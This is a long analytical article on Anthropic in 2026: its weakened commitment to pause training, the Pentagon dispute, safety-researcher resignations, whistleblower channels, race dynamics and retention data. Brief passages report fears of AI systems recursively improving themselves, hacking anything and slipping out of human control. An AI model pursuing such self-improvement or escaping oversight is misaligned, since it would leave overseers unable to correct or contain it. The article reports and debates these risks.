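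"The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Amodei told Patel in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, also reports that he thinks Anthropic makes things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies. Amodei had earlier warned that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, it would "lose and stop existing as a company".

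By the end of February, Anthropic had dropped its best-known safety promise and kept another, at the risk of losing the US government as a customer.

### The promise to stop training

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy dealt with catastrophes, meaning events that would not have happened without an AI model and that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. The higher a model's level, the better the company had to protect it against theft and misuse.

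Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it couldn't yet protect to the required standard. Scaling meant making models more capable, through either more computing power or better methods.

The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was more detailed. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was ready. In the worst case, it would withdraw a released model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to take such drastic steps.

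A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another company passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. So the promise was never absolute, but using the exception would have been embarrassing and very public.

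Anthropic had already loosened smaller parts of the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May it stopped requiring its level-three security to withstand sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized this kind of change shortly before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need level-three protections.

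However, the company was fairly careful to admit small breaches. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) says that one round of safety tests finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

### What Anthropic promises now

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states there that it can't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. Many of its own plans now go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the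 risk.

A few promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors are doing and apply only to models that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic first defined that speedup as compressing two years of AI progress into one.

| If safeguards for such a model fall short and... | Before 24 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or is no longer clearly ahead |
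| Every close rival can show strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, or lower the requirements, admit the overall risk and lobby the US government | No promise to delay, but the board and the Trust must approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway |

The case in the last row is probably the most likely, since several companies are within months of one another and they don't all take the same precautions. It is also the one where a promise to stop would hurt Anthropic most.

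Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by its experience with testing. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But even a large laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

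In the press, the company put more weight on competition. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition". The fuller argument in the policy is that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

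Another good argument for the change, which has little to do with rivals, is that a company that must stop work whenever it finds a model dangerous has a strong reason not to find it dangerous. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model could do the work of a junior researcher. The next threshold after that one required protection against theft by foreign governments. Milder consequences might make the company more honest in its assessments.

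Critics think the promise was made for exactly this situation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" he asks. He adds that many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

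Anthropic didn't breach the policy by changing it, because the 2023 version allowed for course corrections and later versions let the board approve changes after consulting the Trust. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise before it needed the old exception, which would have required a public admission. Changing a rule early is more honest than quietly breaking it later, but someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise has good reason to feel misled.

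### Four more revisions

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February. In April it clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too, and later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In the 8 July version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no rule requires a pause. In September, Amodei announced his precautionary slowdown.

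The July version also narrowed the definition of dangerously fast progress. AI doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic still told investors in November that it might soon cross the threshold. The remaining promises to delay would then start to matter, but one of them requires a clear lead, which Anthropic is unlikely to have with OpenAI and Google so close.

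A less noticed July change may matter more for the company's culture. In February, Anthropic promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Now it must show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a redacted version. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely, "especially in light of the company’s ongoing growth".

Two hundred people are less than 4% of the September workforce. Leaks are a real danger, as Amodei knows from experience, but Anthropic was relying on employees to read the full report and object if the public version hid too much. Far fewer of them may now be able to do so.

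### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week as the rewrite, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government announced that it would designate the company a supply chain risk.

The refusal was limited, as Anthropic had no objection to most military work. Goldman summarises a Washington Post report that a targeting system containing Claude was helping American forces identify and prioritise targets in Iran around the time of the dispute. Someone who opposes any use of AI in war would find little to admire in Anthropic's position.

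Anthropic nevertheless took a large risk. Its Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth at most $200 million, or about 1% of the $19 billion in annualised revenue that Goldman reports for early March. The designation, which the government normally uses against suppliers with links to foreign adversaries, was a far greater threat because it could have scared off many companies that sell to the Pentagon. Amodei couldn't have known how many customers would stay.

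By July the government had not relented. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, as claiming that "there is no AI company more hostile to the warfighter". Relations with the White House were also poor. When officials flagged a security weakness in the summer, Anthropic disputed its severity, and the resulting export controls forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. The October prospectus still listed the Pentagon among the risks to the business.

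The company still did extremely well commercially, and its valuation more than doubled by May. The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic will risk money for a principle, but it turned out to cost the company little. Pausing would have cost much more, because it would have stopped the work that nearly all of Anthropic's future revenue depends on.

One of the two promises was also easier to check than the other. Agreeing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance would have been an obvious breach, whereas deciding whether a model had passed a danger threshold took a lot of judgement. Leaders who want their promises to survive competition should probably make them as specific as the Pentagon limits.

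### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February, 15 days before the new policy came out. NE Herald's *'World in peril’: Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026) quotes his letter to colleagues, in which he warned of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises unfolding in this very moment". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for himself and the organisation to let values govern actions.

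In his letter, he described pressure to set values aside but didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. This supports a milder conclusion than many commentators' guess that he left because of compromises on safety.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was much more direct. He had most recently worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that these companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

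Coxon mainly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors. He expected AIs to become "superhuman systems that can hack anything", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were too focused on beating each other, PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports.

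He left before his equity vested, which made him more credible. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

Anthropic's head of alignment, the research into making AI share human values, echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for such powerful systems, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents. At most companies, a senior employee would hardly agree in public with someone who had just resigned in protest, so this suggests that people at Anthropic can say alarming things and keep their jobs. But agreeing about the danger doesn't answer Coxon's objection to building the technology before anyone had a solution.

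### Ways to object without resigning

Employees who think Anthropic is breaking its scaling policy can report it anonymously or by name. The company promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. It updates the board on these reports every quarter and must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk.

Under the 2025 policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff can now send them either to that officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. They can also ask informally whether something might be a breach, an option Anthropic made public in March.

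AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that this channel covers breaches of the scaling policy but not lawbreaking or other misconduct. Anthropic handles those under separate policies, which weren't public when AIWI wrote its review. Coxon could hardly have used the channel for his complaint, because racing towards superintelligence doesn't breach the scaling policy. An employee angry about losing the commitment to pause would have had the same problem.

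It is also unclear how well the channel would work for a complaint about Amodei. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The scaling policy requires that at least one board member receive any report about the officer's conduct, but it has no such rule for reports about the chief executive.

The law offers some further protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing employees who assess serious risks and report a catastrophic danger. Since Anthropic listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. This may help with safety, because Anthropic described its safety practices to investors, and an engineer who knew one of those descriptions was false could report it as a securities matter.

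Former employees can probably speak more freely than they once could. In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticising the company. OpenAI soon abandoned the practice. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had contained such clauses too. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

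In both the 2025 policy and the current one, Anthropic promises not to use these clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, or to keep the clauses themselves secret. Coxon's interviews are consistent with that promise. But the promise covers only safety concerns and doesn't release anyone from ordinary confidentiality rules, so a former researcher who wanted to publish worrying test results would still need good legal advice.

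### Protesters on listing day

On 19 November, while Anthropic's founders celebrated at the Nasdaq in New York, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was among the speakers. Daniela Amodei had joked from the Nasdaq stage that some people might call Anthropic weird, which she put down largely to its "safety-first" culture.

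Nolan described both scenes in her Fortune investigation of 28 November. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The five are anonymous and can't represent a workforce of more than 5,000. Former employees may also be unhappier than those who stayed, or freer to talk. But their account fits Amodei's reported doubts about why newer employees were joining.

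Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave his name and was much harsher. He told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". They could believe this without thinking Anthropic is the most careless company, if they think it is ahead and expect whoever builds superintelligence first to lose control of it. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has some expertise in the question and a professional interest in it.

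The loss of support among effective altruists is especially striking because they supplied some of Anthropic's early money and staff. The Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety research, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, one of effective altruism's largest donors, also invested. Many in the movement had come to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected dangers, and funding a laboratory run by people who agreed with them seemed a good use of money.

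The company later distanced itself from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. Employees who still call themselves effective altruists are now in an awkward position because some of their friends want to stop the work that pays for their donations.

Losing allies doesn't prove that Anthropic's culture has changed. Someone who wanted a careful company at the frontier in 2021, when AI could do little harm, might reasonably want every company to stop now that AI can do a lot of harm. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. That fairly describes what the company believes, but the protesters doubt that such a race can make anyone safer.

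### Raising standards or speeding up the race

Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not it takes part, and that a careful company can do some good by being among the leaders. Such a company can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical and make rivals look bad if they don't adopt them. When it announced its scaling policy in 2023, Anthropic hoped that competitive incentives would be "directly channeled into solving safety problems", since a company that couldn't train its next model without better safeguards would work hard to develop them.

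Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and some companies built filters like Anthropic's to stop people using their models to make biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such policies from leading developers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, treats the voluntary policies as a foundation for the new laws. A company that refused to build frontier models would probably have had much less influence.

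Opponents can accept all of this and still think Anthropic does more harm than good. Every strong Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their next one sooner, and Anthropic's revenue helps persuade investors to pay for more chips across the industry. Its reputation for care may also draw worried researchers into work that makes AI more capable, such as Coxon's pretraining job.

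Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described the basic problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team building AI decides how careful to be, and a less careful team is more likely to finish first. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know more about one another's progress. The model is very simple and leaves out the possibility that rivals might copy a careful team's methods, but it shows how a well-meaning newcomer could make everyone less safe by making the others hurry.

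Which effect is larger depends on quantities that nobody has measured. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% without Anthropic, and each year of lost preparation adds two percentage points. If Anthropic's example cuts the risk by a fifth but its presence brings powerful AI forward by a year, the chance falls slightly, to 9.6%. If AI arrives two years sooner instead, the chance rises to 11.2%.

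The events of 2026 mostly weaken the idea that rivals will follow Anthropic's example when it requires a large sacrifice. They had copied its policy documents and some of its filters, which took fairly little effort, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI made its own deal. Rivals that do follow Anthropic may also follow it in giving up the commitment to pause. Anthropic's new promise to match competitors' safeguards has a similar weakness, because if every company promised only to match the others, none would have to strengthen its safeguards first.

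Anthropic has increasingly looked to governments to slow all AI companies together. It has backed state AI laws and proposed a regulator that would screen advanced models before release. In July, according to Axios, it joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in petitioning the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. With rules like these, a careful company could keep its promises without losing customers to a careless one. Without them, the race to the top depends on companies setting voluntary examples, and Anthropic decided in February that the most expensive one wasn't worth setting if its rivals didn't do the same.

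## Checking whether the culture has held

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding the company together. To judge that, an outsider has to ask whether people stay and cooperate, whether they believe their leaders, and whether the company acts on its stated purpose. The answers can differ, because rich and comfortable employees might stay for years at a company that had dropped its mission, and people who trusted Amodei completely might still leave because they were tired. Staying probably matters least, but there are far more numbers about it than about trust or purpose.

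### Who stays and who leaves

The best-known retention figure comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), whose May report on technology jobs found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier had stayed through their second year.

SignalFire took its data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and sometimes forget to update when they change jobs. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the retention figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. SignalFire's own definition is stricter and more useful than that of Fortune (2025), which described the figure as the retention rate for employees hired "over the last two years". That would include people who had joined the month before and had hardly had time to leave.

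The group was also small. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so it can't have hired more than a few hundred by early 2023. If the group had 200 people, to pick a number for illustration, chance could move the result by five or six percentage points either way. Anthropic's two-point lead over Google DeepMind therefore means very little, but its 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably real.

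The bigger problem is that Anthropic was a different company when these people joined. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and they joined long before anyone was discussing an IPO. More than half of the September workforce joined after mid-February 2026, and none of those people will have been there two years before 2028. No two-year retention rate can yet include the newcomers whose motives Amodei is said to doubt.

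SignalFire was still using the 80% figure in January 2026. Its next annual report, SignalFire (2026), came out in June and gives no retention rates for individual AI companies. It reports that about 9% of engineers at 12 large technology companies leave, apparently per year, compared with about 13% of sales staff and designers. Keeping 80% of people for two years means losing about 10.6% a year, so Anthropic's early employees left slightly faster than engineers at companies like Apple and Microsoft. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic because the 9% includes people with ten years' service, who seldom leave, but even allowing for that, 80% looks good rather than exceptional.

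### Arrivals and departures

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki counted 22 arrivals at Anthropic for each departure in 2025, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
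| Still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Arrivals per departure (Zeki, 2025 unless stated) | 22 | 5.7 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 3 |
| Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there (Zeki, year to August 2026) | 25% | 14% | n/a | 21% |

SignalFire's Meta figure covers the whole company, not just its AI researchers. Zeki also relies on public information. It leaves out managers, executives and everyone in sales or other non-technical work, so it misses many of the people Anthropic was recruiting in 2026.

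Another SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), seems to contradict Zeki. It describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta together as growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they lose people. That can't be right for Anthropic, whose total headcount went from under 1,000 to 2,300 during 2025. With only three arrivals per departure, growth that fast would mean about two-thirds of the original staff had left within the year. The range fits Meta much better. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) gives Meta two arrivals per departure from the same data, and warns that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for anyone to assess their retention properly.

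### How growth flatters the numbers

Fast hiring makes a company look better on almost any measure of departures, because new employees rarely leave in their first months. In this invented example, everyone who leaves was already employed at the start of the year.

| | Steady year | Headcount doubles | Headcount doubles and more people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
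| Staff at the end | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Leavers | 250 | 250 | 375 |
| Leavers as a share of staff at the end | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Leavers as a share of staff at the start | 10% | 10% | 15% |

When the headcount doubles, the crude departure rate falls from 10% to 5%, even though the same number of people left. In the last column, experienced staff are leaving 50% faster than in the steady year, but the crude rate is still lower.

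Zeki's numbers allow a rough correction for this. Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97%. At those rates, 22 arrivals per departure means about seven people left Anthropic for every 100 there at the start of the year. At OpenAI, 5.7 arrivals per departure means about 21 departures per 100. The growth rates are averages over several years, so neither result is precise, but Anthropic's lead is too large for growth alone to explain.

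Money might explain more of it. Employees with unvested or unsold shares had a strong financial reason to stay through 2025 and 2026 while the share price multiplied, whatever they thought of their colleagues. Shares also attracted new hires. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that one reason for the departures was the appeal of shares in companies that hadn't yet listed. Anthropic lost that advantage when it listed on 19 November.

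SignalFire's 2025 report also compared moves in each direction between pairs of companies. It put the ratio at eight to one in Anthropic's favour against OpenAI, and at nearly 11 to one against DeepMind. If these are simple counts, the companies' sizes account for some of the difference. If a company with 2,000 engineers and another with 400 each lost 2% of them to the other, 40 people would go one way and eight the other, a ratio of five to one between two equally attractive employers. SignalFire accepts that some movement from a larger, older laboratory to a fashionable start-up was to be expected.

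In August 2026 a recruitment firm ranked Anthropic as the American technology company whose staff are hardest to poach, according to the Thai news site RYT9. The ranking deserves little weight because it put Elon Musk's xAI third, though one of xAI's founders had recently joined Anthropic, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

### DeepMind kept its people until it didn't

Google DeepMind's record is a reason to be cautious about all these figures. In SignalFire's 2025 report, DeepMind kept 78% of its people for two years, almost the same share as Anthropic. But Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures at DeepMind fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have left. They include John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work and moved to Anthropic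 in June.

Former staff told Nolan that DeepMind had changed while they worked there. One engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research. People evidently stayed for a good while after these changes, so a company can have high retention even when its culture is already in trouble. Anthropic's 2025 scores date from before it dropped the promise to stop training, before the Pentagon dispute and before most of its present staff arrived.

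Retention is also poor evidence of cooperation. Amodei claimed that people at Anthropic don't backstab one another, but somebody with $10 million of unvested shares will put up with a lot of backstabbing before leaving.

### The founders

All seven co-founders almost certainly still work at Anthropic. They were all there when Bloomberg made its film, and Anthropic's October prospectus lists the two Amodeis and "our five other co-founders" as the members of the LLC that holds the founders' votes. Membership doesn't prove that they still work there, but the prospectus also describes a class of shares for "our employees, excluding our co-founders", which would be odd wording if some co-founders had left. Benjamin Mann isn't a member of the LLC, but that isn't evidence that he has left Anthropic.

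Anthropic's seven co-founders have worked together for more than five years without a public break, which is unusual in the industry. Only three of OpenAI's 11 founders were still there at the end of 2024, and 新智元 reports that Thinking Machines Lab, a much younger company, lost four co-founders within a year. Seven ambitious people who stay together that long must be fairly good at settling arguments, and their record is probably the best outside evidence for what Amodei said about unity at the top.

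The founders' decision to stay is much weaker evidence about everybody else. The founders have reasons to stay that an engineer who joined in June does not: they chose one another, control the company's votes and own stakes worth about $20 billion each.

### Whether employees believe their leaders

The obvious way to check whether the culture has held is to ask employees. Amodei told Patel about Anthropic's internal surveys, but the company hasn't published employees' answers about trust.

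Anthropic has published other research on its staff. Wilmers and colleagues studied jobs there using employee surveys, internal messages, calendars and 17 long interviews, according to Wallstreetcn. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Anthropic could also publish how many employees agree that management's actions match its words, the statement Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales used to measure integrity, and compare its result with those of the firms in their sample.

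A single average would still be hard to interpret. In a 2005 study of managers who changed employers, Wendy Boswell, John Boudreau and Jan Tichy found that job satisfaction rose sharply after the move and then declined, which they called the honeymoon-hangover effect. EconoTimes reported an estimated median tenure of nine months at Anthropic, so about half of the staff may still be in the honeymoon period. It would be more useful to compare people who joined in 2023 with people who joined in 2026, and to give the response rate for each group.

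Reviews on sites such as Glassdoor, where current and former employees anonymously rate a company out of five, are easier to find but have serious flaws. Ioana Marinescu and colleagues compared Glassdoor reviews in *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (2018) and found that people who volunteered reviews gave more extreme ratings than people who had an incentive to write one. Companies can also ask contented staff to post. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal identified more than 400 companies with suspicious one-month jumps in their number of reviews. Anthropic's overall rating also combines reviews from several years, and in most of those years the company had fewer than 1,000 people. Reviews from the past six months are a better guide, and the complaints in them are usually more informative than the star ratings.

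Nolan's five insider sources in November are good evidence that some people saw the safety culture weaken, but they can't show how many did. If just 2% of 5,300 employees were deeply unhappy, a reporter would have 106 people to call. Nor can the admirers who describe Amodei arguing in good faith on Slack show how common their view is. No number of hand-picked interviews can measure the share of employees who hold either view, but a random sample of 300 would estimate it to within about six percentage points.

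In February, Amodei was confident that his staff trusted one another's motives. In August, 新智元 quoted him as warning staff that more and more people were coming for the money and not for the mission. It gives no source for the quotation, which has been translated at least once and may stem from the same events as Axios's report about his doubts. If the quotation is roughly accurate, Amodei no longer thought Anthropic met the standard he had set six months earlier. That counts against the claim that the culture has held, though it also suggests that he was watching for the problem and was willing to tell staff about it.

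### What executives think culture does

A great many executives share Amodei's belief that culture is worth so much of his time. John Graham, Jillian Grennan, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed executives at 1,348 North American firms, public and private, for *Corporate Culture: Evidence from the Field* (2022). They also interviewed chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that together made up more than a fifth of the American stock market's value.

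More than half of the executives ranked culture among the top three influences on their firm's value, and 92% thought improving it would make the firm more valuable. About 85% thought a badly implemented culture made unethical or illegal behaviour more likely. Only 16% said their own culture was where it should be, and the most common explanation was that leaders needed to spend more time on it. Amodei agrees with nearly all of this, but he is much more pleased with his own company's culture than most executives are with theirs.

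None of it shows that culture has these effects. Executives who shape a company's culture for a living have an interest in thinking it important, and they seldom see what would have happened without it. They also tend to judge a culture by the results it is supposed to produce. Barry Staw demonstrated this tendency in 1975 by asking small groups of students to forecast a company's sales and earnings, then telling some groups, at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Students told that their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating, although the groups had not really differed.

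Amodei made his claim just after a year of tenfold revenue growth. Almost any company feels united at a time like that. So his confidence, and that of staff whose shares have risen 24-fold, would be much more convincing if it survived a bad year.

The survey is evidence of what 1,348 executives believe about culture, and its results would look much the same if culture had half the effect they think it does. It still has some value, because executives see things that outsiders can't, and so many of them are unlikely to be wrong about everything.

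### Whether the company acts on its purpose

No statistic measures how well a company has kept to its mission, as a retention rate does for keeping staff. The closest substitute is a record of decisions in which following the stated purpose cost money, and Anthropic's record for 2026 is mixed. It refused the Pentagon's terms and announced a slowdown, but it gave up its promise to stop training and reduced the number of employees who must see its full Risk Reports.

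Anthropic's statements to investors are also part of that record. Mowshowitz thinks the October prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will adopt its other proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry joins in. He also reads it as making recursive self-improvement, which the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters wanted to ban, the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to rivals without it.

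A prospectus is a poor guide to a company's culture, since lawyers write much of it to prevent lawsuits. Public decisions are an incomplete guide too, because outsiders hear about the contract Anthropic refused but may never find out if managers approved a doubtful model. The Risk Reports could disclose some of what outsiders miss, but Anthropic writes them and grades its own progress on its safety goals.

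People also disagree about what the purpose requires. Coxon would count each more powerful model as a breach of it, while Amodei thinks a careful company has to build them. An outsider can check whether Anthropic keeps the specific promises it still makes. This is a lower standard, but both men could apply it and get the same answer.

### Signs to watch through 2027

- Early 2027, after the results for 2026: longer-serving employees may sell another 35% of their shares. If about 80% of each year's recruits still stay for two years once they can afford to leave, that will be better evidence than SignalFire's original figure. A rate below 67%, OpenAI's score in 2025, would count against the claim.
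- February to September 2027: the newcomers' first shares probably vest. A wave of resignations within weeks of people's first anniversaries would suggest that many came for the money.
- After the first-quarter results, probably in the spring: founders may sell up to 29% of their shares. Directors and senior officers must report sales and gifts within two business days, so outsiders can see whether the Amodeis have started giving away the 80% they pledged.
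- May 2027: a year will have passed since Jay Kreps left the board. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust still hasn't filled his seat, the company's main check on its founders isn't working properly.
- About August 2027, if Zeki repeats its count: a fall from 22 arrivals per departure is almost certain once hiring slows, so leavers per 100 existing staff are the better number. About seven would match 2025. More than 20 would put Anthropic where OpenAI was.
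- Every three to six months: Anthropic owes the public a Risk Report. One that described a delayed release and what the delay cost would count strongly in its favour. A missed report would count against it, and so would another cut in the number of employees who see the full version.
- At any time: one founder leaving on good terms would mean little, but two leaving within a year, or one leaving with a public complaint about safety, would undo the best evidence there is for unity at the top.
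- At any time: Anthropic could publish its staff's answers about trust in management, split by year of joining. Even a mediocre result would support Amodei's claim that he acknowledges problems.
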